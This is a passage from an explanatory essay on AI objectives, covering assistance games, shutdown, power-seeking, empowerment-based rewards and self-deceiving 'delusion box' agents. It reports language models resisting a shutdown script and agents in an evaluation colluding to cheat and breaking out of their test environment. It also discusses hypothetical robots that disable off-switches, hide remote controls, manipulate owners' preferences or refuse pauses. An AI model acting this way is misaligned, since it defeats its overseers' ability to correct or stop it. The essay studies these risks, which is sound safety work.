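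Armstrong and Mindermann are fairly hopeful that robots can learn preferences despite their proof, though people would have to supply some of the assumptions. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A robot could start with a few of these and infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that people don't systematically aim for the opposite of what they want would rule out the perverse explanation. It would be harder to specify how much tiredness excuses, and people disagree about such things between cultures and even with themselves.

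### Influencing the evidence

A robot that learns from people may have a reason to influence what they say or do. If its reward is the owner's approval, it can earn that reward by hiding socks under the rug. Supporters of assistance games answer that their robot is rewarded for satisfying θ, that hiding the socks doesn't change θ, and that misleading the owner would only make the robot's evidence about θ less reliable.

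This is a strong reply, but it depends on how the agent is rewarded and where it gets its information. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may have a reason to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their off-switch game, the person is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

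The reply also assumes that θ never changes, although people's preferences do. If a robot's reward depends on what its owner will want next year, it can earn that reward by persuading her to like a mess. If the reward depends on what she wanted when she bought the robot, it will keep serving preferences she no longer has. A designer could tell the robot to respect only changes the owner makes freely, but would then have to define "freely".

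Da Costa and colleagues' definition of well-being is especially vulnerable to this problem. The robot can reduce the harm of an untidy floor from 3.32 bits to 0.15 bits by tidying it or by getting the owner used to the mess until she expects it 90 percent of the time.

### Who writes the rule for reading evidence?

An assistance game still has a fixed objective, which is to satisfy the person's preferences. Its designer has to decide whose preferences count, which preferences are possible, how likely each one is and how behaviour reveals them. If the true preference isn't among the possibilities, the robot can't learn it from any amount of evidence. Inverse reward design has the same limitation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect it to work well unless the robot's initial assumptions allow for something close to the true reward.

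The rule for interpreting evidence therefore takes over much of the role of a hand-made reward function. Designers could write one rule for socks, dishes and passports, and the robot could correct many mistakes about particular tasks by itself. But an error in the rule would affect every task, and the robot would use the same faulty rule to interpret people's complaints about the error.

Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work even when the rest of the system is wrong. In one version of his example, the expected value is 0.9 for a robot hard-coded to obey the command and negative for a robot that decides for itself whether to obey. The protection fails if the robot can avoid situations where the command works, so designers also have to remove its reasons for avoiding them.

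Other proposals make robots accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of fixed objectives is enough to do this in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the robot see different things. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between shorter and longer lives. These are hand-made rules too, but they cover much less than a complete theory of human preferences.

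Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the evidence doesn't yet show whether this loss is justified. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that a script was about to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a later test by researchers at DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Clear instructions can therefore greatly reduce resistance to shutdown without an assistance game, at least when shutdown only prevents a model from finishing a list of mathematics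 problems.

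## What would an agent with only an intrinsic objective do to people?

A robot with only an intrinsic objective has no aim of serving its owner, who matters only through her effect on that objective, as a locked door or a charger does. By contrast, a robot in an assistance game tries to serve its owner, though it may misread her. Nobody has built a highly capable agent with only an intrinsic objective, so the evidence comes from mathematical arguments and small simulations.

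### Power as a means and as an end

Agents with very different tasks can benefit from the same things. A robot that tidies and a program that trades shares could both use money, electricity and protection against shutdown. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that many of them count as forms of power-seeking. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, which is that an agent with more control over the future can expect more reward if rewards are spread evenly over possible outcomes.

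*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that many writers move too quickly from claiming that power would help an agent reach its goal to claiming that the agent would pursue power, which may be harder to establish. For example, controlling the whole street could be of some use to a tidying robot, but the robot might never consider this, or it might find that a laundry basket is enough.

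Some agents have pursued power as a means to other goals. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environment. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated and called it a demonstration of instrumental convergence. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said the agents had worked to improve their internet access because it might be generally useful.

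An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power for its own sake. In the room with 100 switches, the robot's 105 actions give it 6.71 bits of empowerment. If its owner uses a remote control to pause it at random half the time, its actions have no effect on those steps, and its empowerment falls to 3.36 bits. Hiding the remote control would bring its empowerment back to 6.71 bits.

A robot rewarded for tidying also has a reason to hide the remote control, but only while there is tidying to do or a mess to prevent, whereas the empowerment robot always has a reason to hide it. The empowerment robot also gains whenever its influence grows. Another 100 switches, for example, would add about 1 bit to its empowerment.

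A robot rewarded for information gain seeks control only as a means to knowledge. But that aim is open-ended, because a large world always has another locked room to enter or instrument to acquire. People are also among the hardest things in a house to predict, so a curious robot might hide its owner's keys to see where she looks for them. If this made her late for work, the robot would treat that only as another observation.

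### Does a universal agent maximise its own empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that even an ideal reward maximiser seeks power as an end. They start from Self-AIXI, a version of the theoretical agent AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. They have it choose the action a that maximises

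Q(a) − λ ln[π*(a)/ζ(a)].

Q is the expected future reward, π* is the best possible policy, and ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. Averaged over the best policy's actions, the logarithm is the KL divergence D(π*‖ζ), which shrinks to zero as the agent learns to behave optimally. Hayashi and Takahashi then derive, for each step,

variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π*‖ζ).

Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that never exceeds the true value. Because learning reduces the divergence, some researchers conclude that a universal agent comes to maximise empowerment.

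That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Reducing the divergence brings the estimate closer to the true value without changing the true value. Suppose a robot in the empty room has 2.32 bits of empowerment and a divergence of 1 bit. As it learns, its variational empowerment rises from 1.32 to 2.32 bits, but it gains no influence over anything. This learning wouldn't send it to the switch room, where it could have 6.71 bits.

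The extra term is also optional, since Hayashi and Takahashi add it themselves and their agent with λ = 0 is the original Self-AIXI. They acknowledge that the term can vanish when the best policy always takes the same action. They make λ positive in one passage and negative in another, and a positive λ would penalise the actions that the best policy favours. Their agent still maximises an external reward, so the derivation can't show what an agent without such a reward would do.

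A simpler point in the paper does hold. If two regions offer the same reward but one offers more control, a pure reward maximiser may be indifferent between them, while an agent with an empowerment bonus will choose the one with more control. Hayashi and Takahashi extend their warning to an AI scientist that seeks the truth purely out of curiosity. The warning is reasonable, but it follows from what such a scientist would need for its experiments, not from their equation.

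### Instrumental convergence as a formula

Another argument starts from active inference, where an agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Whatever the agent prefers, it can usually do better by predicting further ahead and carrying out its plans more reliably. If its future has no fixed end, it can always improve further. On this argument, minimising expected free energy is a mathematical form of instrumental convergence.

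A robot might have a preference of 0.9 for a tidy floor and 0.1 for an untidy one. If its owner pauses it so often that the floor is tidy on only half of evenings, the risk term is 0.74 bits per evening. If nobody pauses it and it keeps the floor tidy on nine evenings in ten, the risk term is zero. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent pauses, although its preference prior doesn't mention them.

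But risk can't fall below zero, so once the robot has enough control to match its preference, more control helps only if it makes that match more secure or reveals something new. The argument also assumes that the agent plans far enough ahead to foresee the benefits of power, and the active inference agents in the nine-tile grid planned only four moves ahead. The formula is a precise version of the claim that power would help an agent, but it doesn't establish whether a particular agent will pursue power.

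### Can an agent fake its own inputs?

An agent might have less reason to interfere with the world if it could satisfy its objective by deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent writes a small program that can change the next observation before it arrives. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged.

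An agent that seeks reward will use a box that lets it set its reward to 1, the maximum, if it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose it assigns a probability of P to the box existing and would earn an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

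An agent with a single goal needs far less evidence that faking will work before it prefers to fake. In Ring and Orseau's model, the goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching it honestly takes 30 steps and faking it takes one, faking is better when P, the probability that it works, exceeds 2⁻²⁹, or about 1 in 537 million. An agent that seeks correct predictions will also use the delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use it.

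*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box if the box can't produce truly random observations. Ring and Orseau's agent is the early version, which noise distracts, so a random-number generator would suit it. The later version would ignore the generator.

Ring and Orseau didn't consider empowerment, but the box would be ideal for an agent that measures its influence over its own inputs. If the agent could use the box to set each of 200 pixels to black or white, it would have 200 bits of empowerment, about 30 times as much as in the switch room.

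| Objective | What the agent would put in the box |
| --- | --- |
| Reward | The maximum reward |
| Correct predictions | An unchanging picture |
| Unpredictable inputs | Random noise, if the box can produce it |
| Information gain about the world | Nothing |
| Empowerment over its inputs | Any picture it chooses |

An agent that deceives itself can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code other parts of the world can rewrite. A reward seeker with a delusion box can gain no more reward from the world, but it could lose all its reward if somebody reprogrammed it. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It can use the box to fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about threats. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might reach safety by, for example, hiding, negotiating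 or eliminating threats.

The knowledge-seeking agent would protect its code too, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the most suitable design for general AI. They mean that it behaves as its designers intended, not that it is safe for people. It stays interested in the real world, so it keeps experimenting there.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

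A curious agent has no fixed target to over-optimise, so it would eventually stop refilling the sock basket if its reward signal fades with experience, which is true of information gain but not of empowerment or maximum occupancy. Even then, the agent could do serious harm before it runs out of things to learn, because some experiments, such as leaving the gas on, are dangerous on the first attempt.

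An agent seeking a niche, as in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, prefers surroundings it can predict. It should therefore have little interest in chaos, but it could also make its surroundings more predictable by restricting what people do.

Suppose the owner leaves her socks in four places equally often, and the robot's model gives the basket a probability of 0.7 and each of the other places 0.1. The divergence of her habits from the model is 0.62 bits. The robot can reduce it to zero by correcting its model or by getting her to use the basket more, until her habits match the model. The reassuring answer, that the robot will correct its model, assumes that the model can represent her habits and that learning them is easier than changing them.

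Designers could also confine the intrinsic phase to a simulation and add human preferences before the agent meets anyone. The robot could then break simulated plates and lock simulated doors without harming anyone. This is the strongest reply, because reward-free pretraining already works this way in many experiments. But it assumes that the agent can't get out of the simulation, and the OpenAI incident shows that this isn't guaranteed. It also assumes that designers later remove the intrinsic objective, or at least make it weaker than the added preferences. A simulation without realistic people would teach the robot little about them, so it would still have some curiosity about people when it entered the real house.

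### Rewarding the agent for people's power

Instead of removing the signal, designers could point it at people and reward the robot when *they* can influence what happens. In Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, the reward is

R = R_original + c × human empowerment,

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight. The robot doesn't need to know where a person wants to go. If it controls four doors, it opens those that give her new places to reach and ignores one that is too small for her and one that duplicates another route.

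Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. They compared it with a robot that guessed her goal from her movements. The table gives results from 100 trials, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
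| Guessing between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guessing among all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Human empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When the robot that guessed the person's goal failed, it had put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. A robot that valued her empowerment would have moved the block. The empowerment robot was slower than a robot that knew the possible goals, but it didn't rely on a list of goals that could be wrong.

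In a second test, 20 people played a spacecraft-landing game with help from a program that couldn't see the landing site. Adding a bonus for human empowerment raised their success rate from 17 to 33 percent. The program was also rewarded for successful landings, so the result supports empowerment only as a bonus, not as a sole objective. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the program overrode pilots who were trying to land and hovered instead, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere.

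Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained it to continue human-written programs only as far as the text was predictable. Suppose the assistant must stop before the combined probability of its tokens falls below 0.5, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.73, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.29, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

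In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is good evidence that an assistant should stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The link to empowerment is indirect, though, because the method measures how predictable the text is and needs further assumptions to connect that to the programmer's influence.

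### Counting the goals a person could reach

Empowerment in bits ignores human error. A menu with 1,000 dishes offers almost 10 bits, even to someone who can't find the one she wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore measure a person's power by the goals she could actually reach:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where C(g) is her chance of reaching goal g, and the sum covers every goal she might have. Two outcomes that she can choose with certainty give her 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, she has four goals with a chance of one half each, and her power is zero. For a person who would find the right option in a menu of six about 60 percent of the time, six is also roughly the best number to offer.

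In a test of the objective on a small grid, a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It had no task reward and never guessed her goal. So the objective can produce helpful behavior by itself, at least with one person and one obvious obstacle.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) works out what such a robot would do in other situations. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot asks her to confirm before it obeys. In the paper's example, this raises her chance of getting what she wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, after a small discount for delay.

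The results for shutdown are less comforting. In most cases the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because its owner would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working unless it expects her to use the button too often or believes she depends heavily on the robot. An overconfident robot could therefore refuse to be paused because it believes this is better for her. The robot might also mislead people about one another if that helped them coordinate, or do research that only it can understand and gain more power from it than they do.

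Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some important aspects of power. Their robot is therefore more likely to choose higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, which limits the damage if the score is wrong. Someone has to decide how strongly the score should influence its choices.

### Whose power counts?

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant, its user and a bystander on 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than under an assistant that acted at random.

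| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no reason to go there. Empowerment assistants did less damage than goal-inferring ones, especially when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the empowerment assistants treated the bystander as someone who moves at random, while the goal-inferring assistants treated those movements as interference.

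In a further test, they rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. Nothing in the objective determines how much each person should count.

Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. Their robot tries to reduce the sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over everyone, where ξ sets how strongly it protects the weakest. Suppose everyone starts with two options and ξ = 1, the value in their 2025 paper. If there are only two people, the robot can't justify taking away one person's choice, however many options it gives the other. If there are three, it can. When one person loses her choice and the other two each go from two options to eight,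 the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

Protecting one person's last choice against any gain to k others requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1). The minimum is about 2.3 in a household of five and about 33 in a world of eight billion. Designers also have to decide who counts as a person and how to treat people not yet born.

People don't always want more power. Someone who asks a robot to lock away the biscuits wants fewer options tonight, but a robot that only maximises her options would tend to leave the cupboard open. A list of everything she could do also doesn't show which of those things she would like done. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot starts by counting all possible goals equally, then gives more weight to those the evidence suggests she has. The faster it learns, the more it behaves like the robot in an assistance game, and the more it depends on inferring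 her goals correctly.
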